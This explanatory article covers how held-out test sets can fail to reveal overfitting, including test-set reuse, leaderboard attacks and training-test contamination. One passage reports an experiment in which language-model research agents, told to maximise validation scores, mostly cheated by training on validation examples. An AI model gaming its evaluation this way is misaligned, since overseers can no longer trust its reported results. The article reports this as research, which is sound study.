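# Why a held-out test set can fail to reveal overfitting

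## What a held-out test set measures and what it assumes

A held-out test set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to estimate how accurate the model will be on new data. The practice is nearly as old as machine learning, and nearly every published accuracy figure now depends on it. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, built a scanner and used it to record 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, got a copy of the data, trained his character recogniser on the characters from 40 of the writers and counted its errors on those from the other 10. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who tell the story in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), think this may have been the first train-test split.

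Held-out testing is the standard check for overfitting, which means fitting patterns in the data at hand that do not hold in the data one cares about. A model can still pass this check and perform badly in use. Understanding how requires knowing what a test score estimates and when that estimate is reliable.

In classification, the simplest setting, a model takes an input such as a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat". Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training set. The developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose the settings that the algorithm does not fit, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They use the test set for the final estimate of the model's performance. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word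 "test" for data that play no role in development. Common usage is looser, and most researchers who use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, develop and test their models on the part officially named the validation set.

The data distribution, written D, is the probability law that governs which examples turn up and how often. Nobody can usually write it down. Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each one comes separately from the same D. Two accuracies then need separate names:

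- test accuracy, A(S): the share of the examples in a test set S that the model labels correctly;
- population accuracy, A(D): the probability that the model labels a fresh example from D correctly.

Developers can compute A(S). They want A(D), or something beyond it.

### Catching a model that has memorised its training data

A program could get every training example right by storing it. For example, a cat classifier could be a lookup table that holds all the training images with their labels, returns the stored label for any image it contains and guesses for the rest. Its training accuracy would be 100%, but it would do no better than chance on new images. Training accuracy alone cannot distinguish this table from a model that can recognise cats in new images.

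Neural networks can behave much like the table. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters twice, first on the true labels and then on randomly assigned ones. The random labels had no connection to the pictures, so there was nothing to learn from them. The network reached 100% training accuracy both times. On the test images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

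They also randomised only some of the labels and varied the share. Training error stayed at zero throughout, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share grew. So only test error reflected how much of the fit was memorisation. The first run also shows that a network can fit its training set exactly and still be right on most new pictures.

A model's confidence cannot replace held-out labels. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions came to match almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the networks grew more confident as training went on, but their predictions differed more and accuracy was near chance. A memorising network's output for an unfamiliar image depends on its starting weights, and only a comparison with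 the true label reveals this.

### The guarantee for a fixed model

Take a model that is already finished, and a test set of n examples that come independently from D. On each example the model is either right or wrong, and it is right with probability p, its population accuracy. Counting its correct answers is like counting heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The share of heads varies around p with a standard deviation of

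√(p(1 − p)/n).

Since p is unknown, we estimate the standard error by substituting the observed accuracy for p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score and gives the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model with 80% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, so the interval is about ±0.8 points, from 79.2% to 80.8%. If we drew many fresh test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population accuracy. With 1,000 examples the interval widens to about ±2.5 points. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many examples.

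The coin-toss formula uses a normal approximation, which is good for large n. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this approximation. For any fixed model and any distribution, it bounds the probability that A(S) and A(D) differ by ε or more at 2·exp(−2nε²). At 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, this gives a margin of ±1.4 points, which is wider than the coin-toss formula's because the bound holds for every possible accuracy.

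Neither calculation depends on the size of the model, the training method or the number of training examples, which is a major advantage of held-out testing. Most attempts to infer a network's population accuracy from its training performance fail if the network can memorise arbitrary labels, but a test on independent examples works equally well for a network, a lookup table or a set of hand-written rules.

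*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the normal approximation behind the interval is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred test items. The interval's width also depends on n, which must count independent items. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after allowing for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The same problem is common in medicine. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to 30 independent units if the claim is about people who were not in the training data.

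### Two assumptions

The guarantee's first requirement is that the model does not depend on the test examples. Otherwise the coin-toss argument fails, because if somebody picked the model for doing well on these particular examples, its chance of being right on them is no longer p. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call independence "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning". Developers violate this assumption when test examples end up in the training data and, less visibly, when earlier test scores guide later design choices. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that some dependence does not necessarily ruin the estimate, though the error bounds may become much wider and the test set may have to be larger.

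The other assumption is that the test examples come from the distribution the developer cares about. The estimate is valid without this assumption, but only for the distribution the examples came from, so the developer must argue that this is the right one. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for examples drawn from the wrong distribution.

Splitting a collection at random makes the training and test parts resemble each other, but it doesn't make either part more like data from outside the collection. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts how MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was made. In the original government data, US Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. The creators of MNIST shuffled the two sources together before splitting them, so that both parts came from one distribution.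 An MNIST score therefore estimates accuracy on that mixture of employees' and students' digits. Reshuffling the same images cannot show whether a model would be as accurate on other digits, such as those on bank cheques.

The way developers split the data also determines what kind of new data the error rate applies to. Bledsoe held out whole writers, so his error rate was an estimate for people whose handwriting was not in the training data. If he had divided each writer's characters between the training and test sets, he would have estimated the error on more characters from the same writers, which is probably an easier task. Both estimates can be correct, but only the first matters to a post office, which has to read handwriting from new people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the shared distribution of training and test data as a contract that deployment often breaks,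 for example when a medical model moves to another hospital.

### Three failures that go by the name of overfitting

A model may overfit to its training sample. The 50,000 training images have accidental features that other images from the same source lack, and a model that relies on those features is less accurate on other images. Held-out testing was designed to detect this, and it works because the test images come from the same source but do not share the accidental features.

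Developers may also overfit to the test set by using it repeatedly, which is called adaptive overfitting. They learn something from each score about which changes help on these particular examples, and after many rounds they may have selected a model that fits chance features of the test set. Richard Duda and Peter Hart described this in a 1973 textbook as "training on the testing data" and observed that it often goes unnoticed until new test samples arrive. The old test set cannot reveal the problem because the same chance features raise the model's score on it.

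Finally, a model may fit peculiarities shared by the training and test parts of a collection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. At least three rules would have solved the original task (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and all of them would score well on a test set from the same source. Both assumptions of the coin-toss calculation hold here for the collection's distribution,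 so the score correctly estimates accuracy on images with stars and moons in their usual positions, but it doesn't show whether the network can recognize the shapes.

Researchers disagree on whether to call this last failure overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2018) distinguish training set overfitting from test set overfitting and classify the rest as distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the data met in use. Geirhos and colleagues define overfitting more narrowly, as success on the training images and failure on an i.i.d. test set, and say the star-and-moon network took a "shortcut" instead. By contrast, Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes of researchers who "overfit to benchmarks" by building models that exploit artifacts in the data. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026)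 likewise distinguishes fitting one fixed test set from fitting a narrow test distribution, but treats both as overfitting.

The disagreement over what counts as overfitting is mostly about terminology, but it can mislead readers. When a paper reports no overfitting after years of work on one benchmark, it usually means no adaptive overfitting, which is overfitting to the test set through repeated use. Every model on the leaderboard could still have learned a spurious pattern that appears in both the training and test data.

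### Taking a drop in accuracy apart

Suppose that a model has a published score on an old test set S, and that somebody collects a new test set S′ and finds a lower score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a difference into three terms. They work with losses, where the loss is the share of wrong answers, so that accuracy equals one minus loss and every difference changes sign on conversion. Let D be the distribution behind the old test set and D′ the one behind the new. In accuracies, with a positive number always contributing to a drop, the identity reads

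A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

drop in score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The equation is true by construction because the two population accuracies in the middle cancel. It is useful because it assigns each possible cause to a term.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score overstates the model's accuracy on the old distribution. If the model were independent of the test set S, the gap would be only sampling error, less than about one percentage point in either direction for 10,000 examples. Reusing the test set can increase it.

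The distribution gap is the difference between the model's population accuracies on the two distributions, so chance doesn't affect it. The gap is positive when examples from the new source are harder for this model, perhaps because the new collectors chose their images by slightly different rules. It can also be zero for a bad model. For example, the position-reading network would be just as accurate on a second batch of stars and moons in the usual corners.

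The sampling error comes from the finite size of the new test set and can be positive or negative. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap, though textbooks more often use that name for the difference between training and population performance. Because the new examples played no part in building the model, the guarantee for a fixed model applies. With 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of at most ±1 percentage point, and at most ±2 points at 99.99% confidence, so sampling error cannot explain a ten-point drop.

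Suppose a model scores 95% on the old test set and 87.5% on the new one, and its population accuracy is 94% on the old distribution and 88% on the new one. The drop of 7.5 points then consists of 1 point of adaptivity gap (95 − 94), 6 points of distribution gap (94 − 88) and half a point of sampling error (88 − 87.5).

In practice one observes only the 95 and the 87.5. An adaptivity gap of 6 points and a distribution gap of 1 would produce the same drop, and one cannot tell the cases apart from a single model's two scores. One could separate the two gaps if the makers of a benchmark had set aside a second random test set at the start and hidden it for some years, because D and D′ would then be identical and the distribution gap would be zero. Recht and colleagues knew of no such test set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to imitate the original collection procedure and compare many models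 from different years. They reasoned that later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set and should therefore show larger adaptivity gaps.

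## Repeated use of the same test set

Picking the model with the best test score is enough to create an adaptivity gap. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a team has 50 candidate models, each with a population accuracy of exactly 86%, scores them all on the same 200 test examples and reports the best score. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so luck puts some candidates well above 86% and others well below. A single candidate has only about a 2% chance of scoring 91% or more. But among 50 candidates with independent scores, the chance that at least one scores that high is about two in three, and the expected best score is 91.2%. The winner's expected accuracy on fresh examples is still 86%, the same as that of the other 49.

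The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, the winner scored 92.0%, with a 95% interval of 88.0% to 95.5%, which excludes the true value of 86%. The interval doesn't account for the other 49 scores. In their corrected version, they choose among the candidates using only development data, then test the chosen model once on a second set of 200 examples, where it scores 86.0%.

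Real candidates usually make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. The best score of 50 is therefore less inflated than in this example.

### Models fixed in advance and models chosen along the way

If all the candidates exist before anyone sees a test score, the correction is easy. For k models, the probability that at least one test accuracy is off by ε or more is at most k times Hoeffding's bound for a single model:

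2k·exp(−2nε²).

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound. Solving it for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) at confidence 1 − δ. Because the number of models, k, is inside the logarithm, extra models widen the margin only slightly. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 50 and 3.0 for a million.

Developers rarely work from a fixed list of models. When a change raises the test score, they keep it and build the next model on it. With different test examples, the scores would have been different, and so would the later models. The list of models therefore depends on the test set, and the bound, which assumes a fixed list, no longer applies.

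Blum and Hardt use a "boosting attack" to show how far a score can drift. The attacker enters a competition with yes/no labels and never looks at the inputs:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each test example, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages. The vote's margin above 50% grows like √(k/n), while the margin for the best of k fixed guesses grows only like √(log k/n). With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the vote would score about 61% on average and the best single list about 52.6%, though both have a population accuracy of 50%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 labels that determined the leaderboard score and 8,000 that did not. The leaderboard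 score climbed quickly with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

Better scoring methods can only partly solve this problem. Under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no computationally efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models using a test set of n examples.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get round this limit by asking for less. A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows (they state it in losses, here turned into accuracies):

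1. Choose a step size η, for example one percentage point.
2. Receive a model and compute its test accuracy without showing it to the developer.
3. If the accuracy exceeds the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose the best score on the Ladder's leaderboard is 86%. The Ladder returns "86%" for a submission that scores 86.4%, and also for one that scores 80%. A submission that scores 87.3% improves on the best by more than the required step, so the leaderboard moves to 87%. The boosting attack relies on finding out which random lists scored slightly above average, and the Ladder hides this information.

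The proof works by counting. A developer's strategy, however cunning, is a rule that turns the answers received so far into the next model. Under the Ladder, most of those answers repeat the previous one. The published best can rise only about 1/η times, so the rounds in which it rose and the values it reached determine the whole history. After t rounds there are at most 2^B possible histories, where

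B = (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η).

Each history determines the next model, so the list of all models that could be submitted is fixed before the test set is drawn. The list is very long, but the bound for fixed lists still applies. With a well-chosen η, the error of the published best after k submissions is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get below order √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance.

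This bound describes how the error grows, but it is a weak numerical guarantee. For 10,000 test examples and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of more than 15 points, whatever the step size. The evidence that the method works at ordinary sizes comes from trials, in which Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step. In this version, a new model must beat the current best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the two. They call this test heuristic because its usual justification also assumes that the models are independent of the test set. Under a boosting attack adapted to hurt the Ladder, the published score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random guesses. They also reran the 1,785 valid submissions to a real photo-quality contest, and the ranking of the top ten barely changed. Contestants there had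 hardly overfitted, so this trial shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed.

Blum and Hardt remark that researchers who act on a test score only when it is clearly better than the previous best behave as though they were using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard shows every decimal. Later authors took up this remark as an explanation.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions, has in effect run an experiment on test-set reuse for years. It divides each test set into a public and a private part without revealing which examples are in which. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples but see only their public score during the competition. At the end, Kaggle picks the winner by private score. The private part is thus the hidden second test set that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lacked. If the split is random,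 the public score minus the private score directly estimates the adaptivity gap.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It focuses on the 34 scored by plain accuracy, which were analyzed at three levels of strictness.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" first plots private against public accuracy for every submission in 34 Kaggle competitions. Widespread overfitting would appear as a plateau, where public accuracy kept rising after private accuracy had stopped. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the points lay close to the diagonal, meaning that gains on the public part of the test set came with similar gains on the private part. The competition with the most submissions had 35,247.

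Next they kept only the top 10% of submissions by public score, which should be the most adapted to the public test set. In two of the four largest competitions, the points moved off the diagonal by about one percentage point. The public score was too high in one of these, an insurance-purchase task with accuracies around 55%. It was too low in the other, a speech-recognition task, and test-set reuse cannot explain a score that is too low.

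In their strictest analysis, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the remaining gaps were larger than expected by chance. For each submission, they computed how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if the submission's mistakes were split at random between public and private parts of the real sizes. Most competitions they examined closely had more improbable gaps than chance would explain. The top 10% of submissions had the most and each team's first submission the fewest, as one would expect from adaptation. But the calculation ignores that many submissions are near-copies of each other, and with 200,000 test examples even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that some mild overfitting probably occurred and that its size was typically below one point.

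Averaged over all submissions, the public and private accuracies differed by less than two points in most of the accuracy competitions, about equally often in either direction. Five competitions had larger gaps. From the dataset descriptions and forum discussions, Roelofs and colleagues found a likely cause for each:

| Competition | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
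| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Split not i.i.d. |
| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people; split not i.i.d. |
| PadhAI text detection | 90 | 210 | Very small test set |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Very small test set |
| Review sentiment analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Very small test set |

They do not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable, but reuse should do the most damage on small test sets, so the study is least informative about them. They recommend using at least 10,000 test examples. Kaggle contestants also knew that a hidden score would decide the prize, which probably made them warier of the public score than researchers are of a score they both tune on and publish. Still, research benchmarks without such a rule have shown similar results. Models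 ranked in almost the same order on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as on the original ones.

### Why reuse does so little damage

One explanation is that the competing models make similar predictions. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers agree far more than their accuracies alone would require, and showed in theory and in experiments that this lets a test set be reused more before it becomes unreliable. Overfitting by selection depends on the models' scores varying independently. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and are tested on 10,000 examples. If their errors are independent, one is right and the other wrong on 18% of the examples, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.42 points. If they differ in this way on only 4% of the examples, the standard error is 0.2 points,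 and the worse model is less likely to score higher by chance. Two models that agree on 85% of examples can still differ by 15 points in accuracy, so similarity doesn't rule out progress. Better models also tend to be more similar, so a benchmark can become harder to overfit as scores rise.

Another explanation is that a successful model can often be specified with little information. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but end up with a short recipe, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule. Suppose there are M possible recipes, and anyone with the training data could rebuild the model from its recipe. Then at most M models could have resulted, and the bound for a fixed list holds with M in place of k. The Ladder's guarantee is a case of the same argument, with the history of answers serving as the recipe.

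Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this on research agents, which are language models that write training code, run it, read the score and try again. Agents suit this experiment better than human researchers because a fresh copy has no memory of the last run. An "explorer" agent searched for good models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds, using a validation set as the reused test set. Whenever it set a new best score, another agent condensed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A "reproducer" then received this prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code.

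At 38 of 41 such checkpoints, the reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. With an empty prompt, reproducers only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompt did contain what the search had found. The explorer's scores on the validation set and on a hidden set also stayed close throughout. In a language-modelling run, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight, when the prompt no longer had room for details such as the batch size.

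The theoretical bound for such prompts is loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 10,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 14 percentage points for a 32-token prompt. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. The match is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the explorer's own model has a short description.

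A second experiment gives a usable guarantee by telling the explorer only whether each submission had beaten the best so far, which is one bit per submission. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories that end in the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, the resulting margin is 4.7 points at the seventh improvement and 2.4 at the first. A sharper formula for classification reduces the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and checkpoint. The observed gaps on the five classification datasets were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

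Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation performance above all else and giving them the individual validation examples. In several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels that rewarded memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Reproducers with a 128-token prompt failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce is a good but imperfect sign of overfitting. The agents mostly cheated by training on validation examples, which is closer to the problem of test items in training data than to learning from scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how far scores alone could mislead an agent told to maximise them.

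### What happens when people tune on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters (the settings that the learning algorithm does not fit) by test score, but some widely used code selects models this way. PyTorch's official ImageNet example, for instance, keeps the version of the model that scores best on the same data researchers use for their reported results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on test data. They tested eight network designs on each of five benchmarks. For each design on each benchmark, they drew 30 different splits of the data and trained 30 models with randomly drawn settings on each split, for a total of 36,000 models. Within each group of 30, they compared the best test score with the test score of the model that did best on the validation data.

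On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the design. The gain was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small synthetic benchmark, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small collection of sentence pairs. There was no gain in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, 41% of the MNIST-1D runs and 13% of the MRPC runs. On CIFAR-10, this was nearly always because tuning with and without the test set had picked the same model. When Fregonara and colleagues evaluated the chosen CIFAR-10 models on an independent test set, the advantage of the test-tuned models was no longer distinguishable from noise.

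Tuning every design on the test set left the rankings almost unchanged. Two pairs of adjacent designs swapped places, one on MRPC and one on another language task, and in both cases the difference between them was well within the noise. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may tune on test data if they all do so and disclose it. The condition matters because tuning only some models on test data can change the ranking. In their CIFAR-10 results, a VGG network scored 93.58% and a 44-layer ResNet 93.61% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning the VGG network on test data raised its score to 93.71%, above the ResNet's.

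The experiment covers a mild kind of reuse. The search drew its 30 settings at random, so no score influenced the next attempt, and the measured gains come from selection alone. The experiment also does not measure the cumulative effect of hundreds of groups using the same test set for years.

In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn separated the effects of selection and adaptation by comparing random search with Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to propose the next settings. They ran both methods for 250 rounds on 64 datasets, with 100 repetitions each. For the larger datasets, the validation set had 500 examples.

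The configuration chosen by Bayesian optimisation scored better on the validation set than on unseen data, by an average of 3.3 points for two-class problems and 2.9 points for problems with more classes. To isolate adaptation, Schröder and colleagues averaged this gap over all configurations proposed in each round, rather than only the winners. Under random search, this average should stay near zero because proposals don't depend on earlier scores. Under Bayesian optimisation, it rose from round to round, significantly on 41 of 48 classification datasets but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number.

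In a detailed analysis of a census-income dataset, the last proposals were overfitted by about 0.8 points and the selected configuration by 2.2, so selection contributed more than adaptation. Larger validation sets helped random search much more than Bayesian optimisation. With 100 validation examples, the chosen configuration's overfitting gap was 1.1 times as large under Bayesian optimisation as under random search, and with 5,000 examples it was 3.3 times as large. Bayesian optimisation still found better models, even though its scores were too high.

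*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep a change when a benchmark score improves. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples to choose which change to keep. Under existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement, as measured on 50,000 separate examples. Sun and colleagues' own rule, which reveals only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows, accepted no false improvements. Yet the final classifiers were about equally good, within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. Many of the false improvements must have done almost no harm, so a search can make frequent wrong decisions and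 still show a small adaptivity gap at the end.

### Leaderboards with many criteria

The Ladder's protection depends on there being one best score. Leaderboards for language models usually report results on several tasks, and users weigh these differently. Suppose the first model on a leaderboard scores 90% on one task and 10% on another, and a second model scores 60% on both. The second model sets a new record for users who weigh the tasks equally. A third model that scores 10% and 90% then sets a new record for users who care mainly about the second task. Each model is the best so far for some users when it is submitted, so a leaderboard that reports only new records must report all three.

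In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied how large a test set must be to keep the best score accurate for every possible weighting of d criteria, over k adaptively chosen submissions, at a fixed accuracy and confidence. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, as it does under the Ladder. But it also grows exponentially with d, and once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size is of order √k, the same as for scoring every submission accurately. If the number of submissions goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, log k grows by half and √k grows tenfold. Hiding the scores and naming only the approximate winner for each weighting does not remove the √k requirement.

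These are worst-case results, so Allouah and Duchi also ran attacks on stored results from four real language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They generated thousands of random rules that sent each question to one of two language models. They submitted each rule as a new model, used the feedback to choose which rules to keep, and combined those by majority vote, much as in the boosting attack. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a submission set a new overall record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final rule that ranks above all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

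| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, with 250 trials for each. No final rule ranked first on the held-out questions. The rate of false winners was also high under scalar feedback, but this feedback revealed every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a minimum step. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 8.4% under scalar feedback but only to 66.8% under Pareto feedback. Larger minimum steps reduced it further but hid some real improvements.

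Nobody develops language models by submitting 32,768 random rules, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this weakness. Their result removes one reason for confidence, because reacting only to clear improvements is much weaker protection when there are many ways to be best. Model similarity may protect leaderboards with many criteria too, but the Kaggle competitions each used a single score, so they can't show whether the other reasons for confidence are enough. Finding out would require tracing which task scores guided the design of later models and then checking those gains on fresh questions.

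## Overlap between training data and test data

A held-out test exposes memorisation only if the test items are new to the model. The lookup table from the first section, which stores its training images and guesses on all others, scores about 10% on a ten-class test set that contains no training images. If a tenth of the test images are copies of training images, it scores about 19%, and if all of them are, it scores 100%. Its training accuracy is 100% in every case, so the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks as the overlap grows.

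The presence of test examples, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised 10% of the test items and gets 70% of the rest right. Its score is

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 70% = 73%.

More generally, if a model has memorised a share c of the items and its accuracy on the rest is a, contamination adds c(1 − a) to its score. The same leak adds 3 points to the score of the model in the example but only 1 point to that of a model that gets 90% of the rest right. If the leak affects only some models, it can also change their ranking. A model that has memorised no items and has an accuracy of 72% would rank below the one in the example. The three extra points are part of the term A(S) − A(D), even if nobody ever chose a model by its test score.

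### Near-duplicate photographs

The photographs in CIFAR-10 and the related 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 came from automated web searches, which often return the same picture several times with different cropping or colours. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image. An annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row.

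Barz and Denzler found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 had a duplicate in the training set, as did 891 in CIFAR-100. Including duplicates within the test sets, the shares were 3.3% and 10%. The count depends on the definition of a duplicate, and Recht and colleagues had put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%. Most of the pairs Barz and Denzler found came from the same camera shot with different processing. Small alterations do little to stop a network from recognizing a duplicate, because standard training code randomly shifts and distorts the training images, which teaches the network to ignore such changes. A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the duplicated CIFAR-10 images, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicated images and 26.1% on the full test set.

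Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the original source. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The 9% to 14% rise given in their abstract is relative to the original error rate. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The ResNet made 51 more errors on the new CIFAR-10 test set, all among the 325 replaced images, since the others stayed the same. So it got at least 16% of the replacements wrong, about three times its error rate on the other images. If the replacements had been only as hard as the other images, replacing the duplicates would have raised the error rate by only about 0.15 points.

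The ranking of the six networks did not change on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two nearly tied networks swapped places. But all six were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler suspect that the duplicates may have kept researchers from publishing smaller models that generalise equally well but can't memorise the copies.

Overlap can also be harmless. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) examined image models trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million pictures, and then adapted to a smaller task. Removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results. One likely reason is that JFT-300M has its own labels, so a copy of a test image there doesn't necessarily come with the correct test label.

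### Random splits that share people and recordings

The UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series, contains 128 datasets of heartbeats, movements, electricity use and other measurements, each officially split into training and test sets. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced every dataset to its origin and found that in 41 the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the other 24, the two sets share people, recording sessions or other sources in a way that undermines the test. For 65 more datasets, the documentation was not detailed enough to tell. Language-model agents did much of the tracing and people decided the disputed cases, but the search for identical series was a simple comparison of values.

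MiniRocket, a fast time-series classifier, shows how much the copies matter. In the table, the overall accuracy follows from the other three columns.

| Dataset | Test series with a copy in training | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
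| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 100% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% |

PowerCons has the most copies, but they barely raise the score because MiniRocket classifies nearly all the other series correctly. The copies add more than four points on Crop. They lower the score on ElectricDevices because some copies have different labels in the training and test parts, so a model that has memorized the training label gets the test copy wrong.

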